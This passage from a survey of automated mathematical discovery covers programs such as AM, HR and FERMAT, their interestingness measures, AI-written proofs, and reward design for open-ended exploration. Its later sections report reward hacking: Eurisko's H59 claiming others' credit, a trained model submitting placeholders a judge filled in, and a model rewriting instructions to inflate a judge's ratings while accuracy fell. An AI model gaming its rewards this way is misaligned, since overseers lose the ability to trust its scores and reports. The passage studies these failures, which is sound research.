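Some scores also change during a run. HR's parsimony, novelty, invariance and discrimination measures were evolving, meaning that the program recalculated them whenever a counterexample added a new object to its data. AM raised a concept's interest score when it found a new conjecture about the concept. HR's other measures, complexity and surprisingness, were immediate, meaning that the program never revised their values. Graffiti's beagle and echo filters were immediate too.

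Suppose HR has stored only the six groups with up to five elements. In all of them, a * b equals b * a, so the concept "commutative group" puts every group into one category and looks no more informative than the concept "group". HR then adds the smallest non-commutative group, which has six elements. "Commutative group" now separates this group from the others, and its novelty can rise because fewer concepts sort the seven groups that way. Its complexity stays the same because the new group doesn't change how HR constructed the concept.

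Colton and colleagues call immediate measures necessary but often "fairly blunt". An evolving measure can correct a first score, but only in response to what the program itself has found. When AM ran on sets and numbers, a concept's links to calculus or geometry could not raise its score, even if those links were what made the concept important.

### What links the notions to human judgement?

Colton and colleagues say that psychological validation is outside the scope of their survey. They found the six notions by studying programs, so the list describes what the programs' designers thought worth measuring. Several of the designers knew a good deal of mathematics, and Fajtlowicz was a professional mathematician, but that is weak evidence that other mathematicians would rank the same concepts in the same order.

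The survey does offer two comparisons with people's views. Raúl Valdés-Pérez, who studied programs for scientific discovery, had proposed that people assess their output by its novelty, plausibility, intelligibility and interestingness. The first three match notions on the list. The fourth is what the list is meant to explain, so the match shows only that people who think about discovery programs tend to name similar qualities. TPTP's *Automatic Theorem Discovery*, an outline of filters for computer-generated theorems, also includes novelty, surprise, comprehensibility and wide application among its criteria, but it lists an "imprecise understanding of interestingness" as an open issue.

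The other comparison is with the mathematician John Conway, who was asked what makes a good conjecture and answered that "it should be outrageous". Colton and colleagues cite this in support of measuring surprise, but HR's measure captures only part of what he meant. A conjecture is outrageous if it conflicts with what mathematicians expect. HR had no record of their expectations, so it could rate even an easily proved fact about the identity element as surprising.

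A more direct test would be to have mathematicians rank a program's concepts without seeing its scores, then compare their rankings with the scores. DeLaVina's trial of Graffiti's beagle filter comes fairly close. The filter raised the share of conjectures she considered interesting, but she was the only judge and the sample was very small.

### How people rate mathematical problems

*A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings from 111 people with those of 12 language models. It did not test the six notions or any discovery program, and its participants judged contest problems, not concepts or conjectures. But it did measure how much people agree with one another, which limits how well any single score can agree with them.

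The researchers recruited 63 of the participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies. Each rated ten problems from 0 to 100 for interest and difficulty, after thinking about each problem for at least a minute. The full set of 18 had eight problems from American school contests, eight altered versions of these, and two controls that everyone saw. For instance, one original asks for the smallest number of two-digit numbers that add up to 2024, and its altered version replaces 2024 with 500. One control was "What is 28 + 13?", and the researchers excluded six people who rated its interest above 90.

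To measure agreement among people, the researchers repeatedly split the ratings for each problem into two random groups and compared the groups' averages. One group's averages accounted for 71% of the variation in the other's (R² = 0.71, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.87). This shows considerable shared taste, but the problems ranged from adding two small numbers to solving a difficult system of equations, and people can agree about such extremes while disagreeing about which of two good problems is better. A discovery program that has already removed the obviously bad candidates still has to make that harder comparison.

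The models' average ratings accounted for 48% to 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. The researchers compared each model with the average of all the participants, which is less affected by chance than the average of half of them, so the highest figure does not mean that a model agreed with people better than they agreed with one another.

The models did much worse at reproducing the spread of opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured how far, on average, the ratings in one set would have to move along the 100-point scale to match the other set. The distance was 9.5 points between two groups of people, and between 15.6 and 21.9 points for 11 of the 12 models. For Mistral 7B, a small model, it was 12.4, but it rose to 19.0 when the researchers made the model's answers less random. Its closer match may therefore come more from random variation than from anything like a range of tastes.

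HR's weighted sum gives each concept one number, so at best it can match one user's preferences or an average across users. Mishra and colleagues ask whose judgements a model should match and how much mathematical experience those people should have. In HR, whoever set the weights made that decision.

### What Olympiad competitors liked

The other 48 participants were competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Each rated four Olympiad-level problems and could choose whether to see a solution first. They also selected reasons for their ratings from a list. The three most common reasons for finding a problem interesting were that its statement was simple and elegant, that its solution needed no sophisticated techniques, and that its solution was elegant.

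A preference for simple statements fits the programs' measures of comprehensibility. But the other two reasons concern the solution, and a program that has just made a conjecture doesn't have one. Of the five programs, only HR scored proofs, and it gave more credit to longer ones. This does not directly contradict the competitors' taste, because an elementary solution can still be long. However, none of the six notions covers the elegance of a proof.

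Other reasons on the list were closer to the programs' measures, including a surprising result, a problem unlike any the competitor had seen, and ideas that might be useful in other problems. The competitors also rated how important each reason generally was to them, and their answers for every reason ranged from "not important" to "very important". When the researchers asked each model the same questions 50 times, most models used only one or two of the four possible ratings for a given reason.

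Most of the Olympiad problems had ratings from only one or two people, so the researchers could not compare people and models problem by problem. They also note that contest problems cover a narrow part of mathematics and that their participants included neither beginners nor experts. The models all date from 2025 or earlier. Contest problems also have known answers, whereas a discovery program has to choose among statements that may be false, trivial or impossible to settle.

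Research on related questions gives the programs' designers mixed support. Mishra and colleagues cite psychological experiments from the 1960s that linked interest in patterns and shapes to their complexity, novelty and incongruity. Novelty and incongruity resemble two of the six notions, but HR scored the least complex concepts highest. *Beauty Is Not Simplicity*, a study by Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein that Mishra and colleagues also cite, examines how mathematicians appraise proofs. Because it is about proofs, it doesn't refute HR's preference for simple concepts, but it is a reason not to treat simplicity as a measure of every kind of mathematical merit.

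### Later use and connection

No immediate measure can detect the theorems that a concept later helps to prove or the subjects it connects, even if the measure perfectly matches people's first impressions. Colton and colleagues add that often only an expert can tell whether an invention has far-reaching implications.

Evolving measures, such as the number of conjectures and theorems that a concept leads to, seem to help, but they can also give a trivial concept a high score. Epstein recalls in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery* that GT once generated many examples of, and proved many theorems about, a "new" concept that turned out to be graphs without any edges.

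A graph without edges would score well as a concept because it is so trivial that theorems about it are plentiful. For example, it has no cycles, every vertex has degree zero, and any division of its vertices into two groups leaves no edge inside either group. HR's measure of difficulty would have given these theorems little credit because their proofs are short, but a difficult theorem can also be useless.

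Epstein also thinks that AM's elaborate rules for interestingness had little effect on the path it took. Lenat's experiment with equal starting worths partly supports her. If she is right, AM's good discoveries are poor evidence that its measure agreed with mathematicians, because AM might have made many of them with a different measure.

The best defence of the programs' measures is that a filter can be useful without recognising importance. Colton and colleagues recommend looking at a program's first interesting results and then adding measures that increase the yield of similar ones. Suppose a program produces 1,000 concepts, of which an expert would consider 20 worthwhile. A crude filter keeps half of the worthwhile concepts and a tenth of the rest. The expert then has 108 concepts to read, and the share of worthwhile ones has risen from 2% to about 9%. The filter has discarded ten worthwhile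 concepts, but the expert might never have found them among the 1,000.

*Automated Conjecturing*, a blog post by the company RelationalAI, makes a claim of this kind for touch numbers, which it calls "remarkably effective" even as the only filter. Its example is TxGraffiti's conjecture about regular graphs. Davila's later filter discarded a form of that conjecture as redundant, so two reasonable filters can give different results even for a statement that mathematicians thought worth a published proof.

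The reply is much stronger for filters that shorten a printout than for scores that guide a search. In the example, the expert sees half of the good concepts. Suppose the program instead applies the same filter at every step and builds only on concepts that pass. If a good concept is the fourth in a chain, and each concept in the chain has an independent 50% chance of passing, the program will reach and keep it only one time in 16. If the three earlier concepts look dull and each has only a 10% chance, the chance of reaching and keeping the fourth falls to one in 2,000.

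## Can a program learn the measure instead?

Lenat wrote AM's rules for judging concepts by hand, and HR's users chose the weights for its measures. George Tsoukalas and colleagues instead used a computer to search for a measure that leads to good mathematics. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, their 2025 paper at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, describes FERMAT, which builds theories much as HR does, and EvoAbstract, which uses a language model to write interestingness measures for FERMAT. People still had to decide what counts as good mathematics, which they did by listing known concepts, conjectures and theorems for the program to rediscover.

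### How FERMAT builds a theory

FERMAT stores its current theory as a network of definitions, conjectures and theorems, with an arrow from each item to anything the program has built from it. For each definition it keeps a formal version, a Python function that tests whether something is an example, and lists of examples and non-examples. The function can return "unknown", because some definitions refer to infinitely many numbers and no program can check them all.

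Each move changes this network. Nine production rules make new definitions, and most of them follow HR's. One that does not is *map iterate*, which applies an operation repeatedly and so lets FERMAT start from little more than counting. One route from there to the primes is:

1. *Map iterate* repeats "add one" n times, starting from x, which gives x + n.
2. *Map iterate* repeats the addition of x, starting from zero, which gives multiplication.
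3. *Exists* turns "x × z = y" into "some z satisfies x × z = y", which means that x divides y.
4. *Size* counts the divisors of y, which gives τ(y).
5. *Specialize* keeps the numbers for which τ(y) = 2.

Four more rules produce conjectures that one concept implies another, that two concepts are equivalent, that a concept has no examples, or that its only examples are those in a given finite set. FERMAT passes each conjecture to Z3, an existing theorem prover, with a limit of two seconds. Z3 may prove it, find a counterexample, or run out of time.

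### How a measure steers the search

In FERMAT, an interestingness measure is a short program that takes an item and the current theory and returns a number. FERMAT uses the measure twice in choosing each move. It first scores every definition in the theory and picks a few at random, favouring those with high scores. It then lists the moves it could make with them, simulates a random sample of those moves, and scores what each would produce. It makes one of the simulated moves, again chosen at random but favouring high scores. FERMAT therefore sometimes tries low-scoring ideas, unlike AM, which always took the top task on its agenda.

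To test a measure, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran FERMAT with it for 60 seconds at a time and gave the program one point whenever it built something on their list. The list for number theory had 180 items, mostly from an introductory textbook, ranging from the fact that every number divides itself to Goldbach's conjecture. Another list had 67 items for a finite field with 27 elements, a small number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

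EvoAbstract searches for high-scoring measures, which are written as programs and kept in four separate populations. In each of 64 rounds, it gives the language model GPT-4o-mini some of the best programs from one population and prompts it to write a better one. The new program can use ready-made functions that return basic facts about an item, such as how many steps it took to build, how many examples it has and how many other items depend on it. FERMAT then tests the program in 16 episodes, and the program's score affects whether it is included in later prompts.

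Every eight rounds, the language model also looks for useful pieces of code in the best programs and rewrites them as named functions, which go into a library that later programs can use. Without the library, EvoAbstract is essentially the same as FunSearch, an earlier method that evolves programs with a language model. One full search took about 18 hours with 64 parallel workers.

### Results

The comparison included random choice and several measures from HR. "Comprehensibility" is one divided by the number of steps used to construct a concept, which HR called complexity. "Applicability" is the share of known instances that are examples of the concept. The researchers also had GPT-4o, a larger model, write 64 measures without feedback on how they performed.

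The table shows the average number of listed items FERMAT found per episode from each of three starting points. The first had only zero, "add one" and equality. The second also had addition, multiplication, divisibility and a few other basics. The third was the finite field.

| Measure | Counting | Arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| Novelty | 4.50 | 5.14 | 2.26 |
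| Parsimony | 4.94 | 4.85 | 2.56 |
| Applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| Comprehensibility | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
| HR measures, equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch, best program | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract, best program | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

The evolved measures beat every hand-written one from all three starting points. They led to more than two and a half times as many items as comprehensibility, the best of HR's measures, when the program started from arithmetic. The advantage was much smaller when it started from counting.

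These results compare the evolved measures only roughly with HR itself. HR's users chose weights to suit their purpose, whereas the equal-weight version gives the one measure that worked well no more weight than others that barely beat random choice. The parsimony measure also differs from HR's. The printed formula for novelty is the share of items that have the same examples as the concept, so it gives higher scores to less unusual concepts, the reverse of what HR did. If the code follows the formula, the poor result for novelty is weak evidence about HR's version. The evolved measures also had an advantage because they were selected repeatedly using the same kind of score that appears in the table, and nobody tuned the hand-written ones this way.

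The last two rows compare FunSearch, which has no library of reusable functions, with EvoAbstract, which has one. FunSearch did better from two of the three starts. EvoAbstract was ahead by about 1.6 items when starting from arithmetic, but its four runs there varied so widely (a standard deviation of 10.5) that the difference means little. EvoAbstract tended to improve faster at first and then stall. Tsoukalas and colleagues attribute this to "lock-in", in which the language model keeps reusing the functions it already has instead of producing varied programs. The library made the programs easier to read, but the gain over HR's measures came from the cycle of writing, testing and selecting programs.

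GPT-4o's weak results support the same conclusion. The prompt asked it to favour features that mathematicians would find interesting, yet on average its measures did little better than random choice. One measure gave the most weight to the depth of a concept's construction. Every new concept is deeper than the ones it came from, so FERMAT kept building on its latest and most convoluted concepts. Language models can predict people's average ratings of contest problems fairly well, but here a plausible description of interesting mathematics did little to help FERMAT find any.

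Even with the best measures, FERMAT made limited progress. Starting from counting, it reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and τ(n). Starting from arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes. In the finite field, adding three copies of any element gives zero. FERMAT built this operation but never conjectured that the result is always zero.

FERMAT found few of the listed conjectures in any domain. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest that a conjecture can be stated correctly in fewer ways than a concept can be defined. The time limit may also have discouraged conjectures, because 30 conjectures that Z3 could not settle would use up a whole episode. A measure could therefore score better by steering FERMAT away from difficult statements.

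By the time FERMAT found the primes, the theory had usually grown so large that the useful next moves were hard to find among all the others. FERMAT also kept many duplicates, because checking whether definitions were equivalent took too long.

### What one evolved measure rewards

The best program that EvoAbstract found from counting is a weighted sum, like HR's, but with ten parts:

| Part | Weight | How the program calculates it |
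|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.20 | (Ancestors + descendants) ÷ (1 + concepts + conjectures in the theory) |
| Depth | 0.15 | Construction depth ÷ (1 + concepts in the theory) |
| Connectivity | 0.15 | From the number of direct parents and children |
| Uniqueness | 0.10 | Different examples ÷ (1 + examples) |
| Complexity | 0.10 | Items used to build it ÷ (1 + depth) |
| Proof | 0.10 | 1 for a proved theorem, otherwise 0 |
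| Age | 0.10 | From the number of steps since FERMAT built it |
| Arity | 0.10 | From the number of inputs |
| Example balance | 0.05 | Examples ÷ (1 + non-examples) |
| Rule diversity | 0.05 | Different rules used ÷ (1 + rules used) |

It then multiplies the total by 1.3 for a concept or 1.2 for a conjecture.

The names and weights are a poor guide to what the program does. "Uniqueness" depends only on how many examples a concept has, not on how it compares with other concepts. A concept with four examples gets 4/5 and one with 19 gets 19/20. Depth has one of the larger weights but adds little to the total. In a theory with 99 concepts, a concept of depth 5 scores 5/100, which adds 0.0075.

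Example balance has one of the smallest weights but can outweigh everything else in the score. A concept with 20 examples and 20 non-examples gains about 0.05 from it. A concept with 20 examples and no non-examples gains 1, because the published code sets no upper limit on this part. The number of non-examples depends partly on how FERMAT collects them. For a concept made with *exists*, FERMAT can't confirm a non-example by searching, since it would have to rule out infinitely many numbers, so it uses Z3 to certify a few random cases. This part of the score may therefore depend more on which rule built a concept than on the concept itself.

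Influence gives a concept a higher score the more descendants it has, so once FERMAT has built a lot on a concept, it is more likely to build on it again. AM's method of passing interest from one concept to its relatives worked in a similar way. This feedback may help explain a fault that Tsoukalas and colleagues noticed in their best measures. Equality was useful at the start, but the measures kept rating it too highly, which filled the theory with redundant or empty statements.

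FunSearch's best program from the same starting point instead favours recent items, with a bonus that halves about every 14 steps. It also favours simple concepts, because it divides two of its largest parts by a quantity that grows with depth. Simplicity was the only one of HR's preferences that worked well by itself. Both programs use only FERMAT's own record of what it has built, so neither can detect that a concept would be useful in some other part of mathematics.

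### The list behind the score

A measure evolved in this way is only as good as the list used to evaluate it. HR's refactorable numbers would score the same as a worthless concept unless someone had put them on the list, and so would an important new concept.

The list is also a crude summary, since it gives the fact that every number divides itself as much weight as Goldbach's conjecture. It deliberately includes some concepts more than once because FERMAT can reach them by different routes. For example, FERMAT can get the even numbers from "divisible by two" or from "twice some number", and a program that finds both versions could score twice. A measure that led FERMAT to a dozen elementary definitions would score 12 points, while one that led it to the primes and Goldbach's conjecture would score 2.

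In 1960 Wang considered using existing mathematics as a guide, but objected that this means looking backwards. HR's target categorisations had the same limitation. Unlike those targets, FERMAT's list does not give the program a way to recognise any particular concept, and the measure does not use the list when it runs. A measure that had learned something general about good concepts could therefore be useful where nobody has a list.

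Tsoukalas and colleagues evolved each measure with the same list they used to report its score, so their experiments do not show whether this happens. A stronger test would be to evolve a measure on one part of mathematics and try it on another, or to hold back everything discovered after a certain date. A measure that did well on such a test would still favour the kinds of concept that mathematicians already value, but it would at least have picked out some that were not used to select it.

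### Rewarding difficulty

A program can do without a list if it sets its own problems and rewards those of the right difficulty. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a system that starts with only the axioms of a subject. A single language model, initially random, proposes conjectures and guides the search for proofs. The system restricts the model's output so that every conjecture is well-formed. Minimo aims for conjectures that are hard but that it can still prove.

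As an invented example, suppose the prover in such a system makes ten attempts at each conjecture, and the reward is the share of attempts that fail, provided at least one succeeds.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| x + 0 = x | 10 | 0 |
| A harder identity | 2 | 0.8 |
| A false statement | 0 | 0 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 0 | 0 |

The system learns to propose more statements like the harder identity, and the prover trains on them. Once the prover succeeds nine times in ten, the same identity scores only 0.1, so the system has to find something harder. Minimo also learns from failed proof searches by relabelling parts of them, so that a statement it reached by accident counts as a goal it achieved. Poesia and colleagues report that it improved at posing and proving conjectures in propositional logic, arithmetic and group theory.

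This reward avoids some of the faults of earlier measures. GT's theorems about graphs without edges would earn nothing, because they are too easy. A program that uses this reward also can't run out of things to find, as AM did, as long as the prover keeps improving and harder provable statements remain.

But difficulty is a proxy for what makes a good training exercise, which is different from what makes a theorem interesting. Larson could hardly imagine an interesting new statement in propositional logic, yet Minimo can find hard ones there indefinitely. Proving the product of two very long numbers from the axioms may be laborious, but the result is of no interest. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines, so a strong prover would get little reward for the theorem. Wang's test for a deep theorem required a short statement as well as long proofs. A reward for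 difficulty alone doesn't require the statement to be short, so a system can earn it by making its statements longer.

The reward also depends on the prover. Goldbach's conjecture earns the same reward as a false statement until the prover can settle it, much as HR gave a difficulty of zero to any conjecture that Otter and MACE left open. Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that Minimo's conjectures are restricted to the definitions it starts with. Because Minimo makes no new concepts, its reward never measures whether a definition is worth having. *STP* (2025), by Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma, uses the same cycle of conjecturing and proving to train large language models as provers.

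### Choosing among 722 manuscripts

By 2026, language models could write proofs for research problems faster than mathematicians could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Mathematicians had already decided what was worth working on by posing the problems and failing to solve them, so the model did not have to choose.

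OpenAI then had to choose which results to release. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives the average amount of computing used (equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro) and describes how the company would handle corrections, but gives no criterion for the choice. International Business Times reports that the company released the manuscripts it judged significant enough. Chip's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) adds that staff picked the results that seemed particularly important to them. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had stressed that each of its ten selected results solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing open problem.

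If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results on about 9% of the 4,000. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) points out that the company has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders can't tell whether a missing problem was too hard or whether the staff found its solution dull. Lenat's report on Eurisko similarly lacked data on the concepts that the program had not rated interesting.

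Checking the proofs was a separate matter. Hindustan Times reports 127 solved problems with proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checkable proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs; OpenAI may have added more by then. On 7 October the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

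A Lean proof also guarantees only the statement someone wrote in Lean. In September, the same model had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean version did not match the paper's argument, although Hansen thought the Lean code did contain a solution. Formal checking also can't establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science notes.

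Mathematicians had to judge importance themselves, and some were astonished. One manuscript contains a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of primes, has no zeros in a region where nobody had been able to exclude them. Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, said that a person who did this would get "an instant Fields Medal" (Roberts, *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*). *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites a count of 90 solutions to problems on a list of the top 500 in mathematics. Like FERMAT's score, that count measures success against a list of what people already valued.

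Others disputed that solving listed problems was the right aim. In *Slopocalypse*, Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, argues that mathematicians earn credit for solving open problems only as a proxy for new understanding. He thinks OpenAI set out to collect as much of this credit as possible. In an open letter written after the Navier–Stokes proof, 28 Fields medallists had warned that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or questions. According to *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* in The Indian Express, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, rejected the claim that the October release advances mathematics at all.

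The critics' case is strongest where people can't follow the proof. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes Javier Gómez-Serrano, a Brown University mathematician who uses AI in his research, as saying of the 166-page Navier–Stokes manuscript that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much", though he thought serious rewriting could make it useful. An open problem was a good proxy as long as solving it usually required someone to understand something new. That link is weaker when a model writes the proof, but it has not disappeared. Kontorovich was reacting to the result itself, which other mathematicians can use even if they learn nothing from the proof.

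*About FrontierMath* describes how Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tries to grade the significance of a collection of open problems before any machine solves them. It uses mathematicians' judgments to sort the problems into tiers of importance, so that it could report how many in each tier AI systems have solved.

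## What do these programs show about rewarding open-ended exploration?

A program that explores without a set problem can fail through exhaustion, drift or gaming. In exhaustion, nothing the program can reach scores well. AM came close when it warned that no task on its agenda had a worth above 200. In drift, dull things score well, as when TxGraffiti's touch number favoured a bound that turned out to be nearly useless. In gaming, the score rises without the work it should measure, as when Eurisko's heuristic H59 added its name to other heuristics' discoveries.

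Someone who watched only the scores would notice exhaustion, because the scores fall; AM, for example, could detect when it was short of good tasks. They would not notice drift, when scores stay high, or gaming, when scores rise. Lenat could not detect H59's trick from its score.

### How selection favours errors

A simple calculation shows how drift arises even when a score is fairly informative. Suppose the true values of a program's candidates are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nobody can observe these values. The program has only a score for each candidate, which is the true value plus an independent normal error with standard deviation 2. It generates 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

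Suppose a program scores 1,000 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The true values and the scoring errors are independent and normally distributed around 0, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The scores then have a variance of 1² + 2², or 5. True values account for one fifth of that variance, so a candidate's expected true value is one fifth of its score. The highest of 1,000 normal values lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages about 3.24 × √5, or 7.25, and the candidate with that score has an expected true value of about 1.45. The candidate that is truly best has an expected value of 3.24, but the program usually discards it.

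| Candidates | Truly best | Top scorer, error of 2 | Top scorer, error of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 2.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.17 | 3.44 |

Making a thousand times as many candidates raises the expected value of the winner from 1.45 to 2.17. Halving the error while keeping the original number of candidates raises it slightly more.

In this example the winner is still much better than the average candidate. That advantage can vanish if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are far more common than in a normal distribution. To score above 10, a candidate worth 2 needs an error above 8, while a candidate worth 0 needs an error above 10. With the normal errors of the example, the better candidate is about 110 times as likely to succeed. If the chance of an error larger than x is instead proportional to 1/x³, the better candidate is only about twice as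 likely to score above 10, and only 6% more likely to score above 100. With such errors, a larger search raises the winning score and so makes true value matter less.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the selection threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the selected candidates back to the average. If the errors have sufficiently light tails and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising. Scores from two models that rate language models' answers seemed to have light tails. But Kwa and colleagues think error and value are probably not independent in practice.

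Capping the score prevents this kind of collapse, so the uncapped part of EvoAbstract's best measure was a risk. However, a program can still reach the cap without doing the work, as H59 almost did. The calculation also treats the errors as fixed, whereas a program that learns from its scores can move towards whatever produces the largest errors.

### Rewarding improvement

One remedy is to reward a program only for improving on what it already has, as Graffiti's Dalmatian heuristic did. The program then can't earn a reward twice for the same idea. But the improvement may be trivial, and once the accepted bounds are exact for every stored graph, no new bound can earn a reward.

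The size of the reward matters too. Suppose a program gets one point for each improvement and finds a way to tighten a bound by 8. It would earn one point for reporting the result in one step and eight for reporting it in steps of 1. Making the reward proportional to the size of the improvement would make the totals equal.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, scored language models' claims by how much they improved on what other models already expected. The claims were about two tables of machine learning results, for instance that one change to a neural network helps more when another part has a certain setting. The tables were complete, so the researchers could check every claim. They had a panel of other models estimate how likely each claim was, and calibrated the estimates against the tables. A true claim earned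 1 minus the panel's estimate, and a false one lost the estimate. With an estimate of 90%, a true claim earned 0.1. With an estimate of 30%, a true claim earned 0.7 and a false one lost 0.3.

On one table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better when it drafted 30 claims and then selected ten than when it wrote only ten. Its total rose by 1.77 per run, and the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%. However, most of the gain came from a few claims that appeared in many runs. Without the ten claims that contributed most, the gain was only 0.07.

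A model could also raise this score by giving up many likely truths for a few unlikely ones. To guard against this, Yang and Shi generally counted a higher score as an improvement only if the share of true claims was at least 80% of the comparison figure. They also stress that a claim that surprises a panel of language models may not surprise an expert.

### Rewarding progress in compression

A program rewarded for finding things it predicts badly might watch television static forever, because static stays unpredictable even though there is nothing in it to learn. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since the early 1990s, proposed rewarding progress in compression instead.

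*Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (Herrmann and Schmidhuber, 2026) defines compression progress as the decrease in the total number of bits needed to describe the program's model of the world and to describe its data using that model. The program receives this decrease as its reward.

For example, a program stores 1,000 yes-or-no answers about the numbers from 1 to 1,000, which takes 1,000 bits. It then finds that the answer is "yes" exactly for the squares, a rule it can write in 60 bits. The reward is the 940 bits saved. Seeing the same list again brings no further reward. A list of 1,000 coin tosses also brings no reward, because almost certainly no rule shortens it.

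A valuable result can score low on novelty but high on compression. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) points out that a reformulation may add no new fact and still be valuable because it shortens many proofs. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) suggest a related test, in which a program justifies choosing a result by how much that result shortens the proofs of others.

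The main weakness is that a program has to predict its progress to choose what to work on, but can measure that progress only after doing the work. Herrmann and Schmidhuber studied an idealised learner that tries increasingly complex models of the same data. They proved that, under two standard assumptions about what data the learner is likely to meet, each additional bit of complexity without an advance roughly halves the chance of another advance. The size and number of earlier advances matter much less. Under a third assumption, which favours data that a computer can produce quickly, the learner should expect almost no further progress.

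The theory involves running times that no real computer could manage, but experiments on three very simple computing systems, including the programming language Brainfuck, showed the same trends. The practical advice is to work on whatever has produced an advance most recently.

Lenat had reason to be wary of such advice, because he observed that a field of research often seems to stagnate between bursts of discovery. A program that left each topic as soon as progress slowed would make only superficial discoveries in many fields. This was one reason he gave each of Eurisko's topics its own agenda. A program that followed the advice strictly would probably have abandoned Fermat's last theorem long before anyone proved it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that long periods of stagnation sometimes end in an advance, but under their assumptions such cases are rare.

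Credit assignment is also difficult, because a learner usually improves after seeing many pieces of data, and it isn't easy to tell which ones helped. A program that makes its own data could game the reward by producing lists with simple hidden patterns and then "discovering" the patterns.

### Rewarding novelty

In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described a more radical remedy called novelty search, which has no objective. Gangloff summarises it as an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the candidates whose behaviour differs most from anything seen so far. This can help when the direct route is a dead end. If the only way out of a maze first leads away from the exit, a program rewarded for moving closer to the exit may never escape, while one rewarded for reaching new places will eventually try the other direction.

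In mathematics, a program rewarded only for novelty could keep earning rewards forever without finding anything worth knowing. It could define the numbers with exactly 17 divisors, then those with exactly 18, and so on. Each definition would count as new because it picks out a different set of numbers.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber make a more general objection to rewarding programs for finding rarely seen things. If a program can reach everything several times, it ends up visiting everything equally often and stops learning. If there is too much to visit, the reward depends entirely on which things the program treats as similar. In the example, someone could count all definitions of the form "exactly k divisors" as one kind, but that requires judging which differences are interesting.

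### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Protected code of the kind Lenat added after H59 stops a program from editing its score, but the program can still influence the score through the work it submits.

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Debate as Reward*, when they trained a language model to propose research ideas. A separate judge model compared each idea with the abstract of a published paper on the same question and gave a reward if the two matched. The model in training could not alter the judge, but it learned to write ideas that were too long, too vague, or full of irrelevant detail.

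The model also learned to submit placeholders such as "... the answer part ..." in place of an idea. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning and rewarded the match, so the model, like H59, got credit for work it had not done.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty ways of instructing the judge before choosing a system in which two models discuss each idea and a third decides. They tested the judges on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. With a single judge, 85% of the rewarded ideas deserved their reward, and with the final system all of them did. But the researchers had used the same examples to compare versions during development, so the perfect result may not hold for new kinds of trick. The reward is also limited to ideas that resemble already published papers.

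Yang and Shi tested what happens when a system aims for high ratings from a judge it can't alter. The judge was a language model that rated the novelty and quality of claims, and its ratings seemed sensible at first. It gave higher novelty ratings to claims that other models rated as unlikely, and its quality ratings tended to rise with the number of true claims (a correlation of 0.53).

Another model then revised the instructions for generating claims over three rounds to raise the judge's ratings. The new instructions banned two types of claim "because experts find them obvious", but these were the types most often true. The judge's ratings rose for both tables and all three models that generated claims, while the share of true claims fell by 46% to 68%.

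On one table, the new claims were also true less often than earlier claims of the same type (35% to 43%, compared with 80% to 96%). A second judge, from a different company, rated the new claims higher for novelty and lower for quality in every comparison. The experiment tested only one set of revised instructions, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

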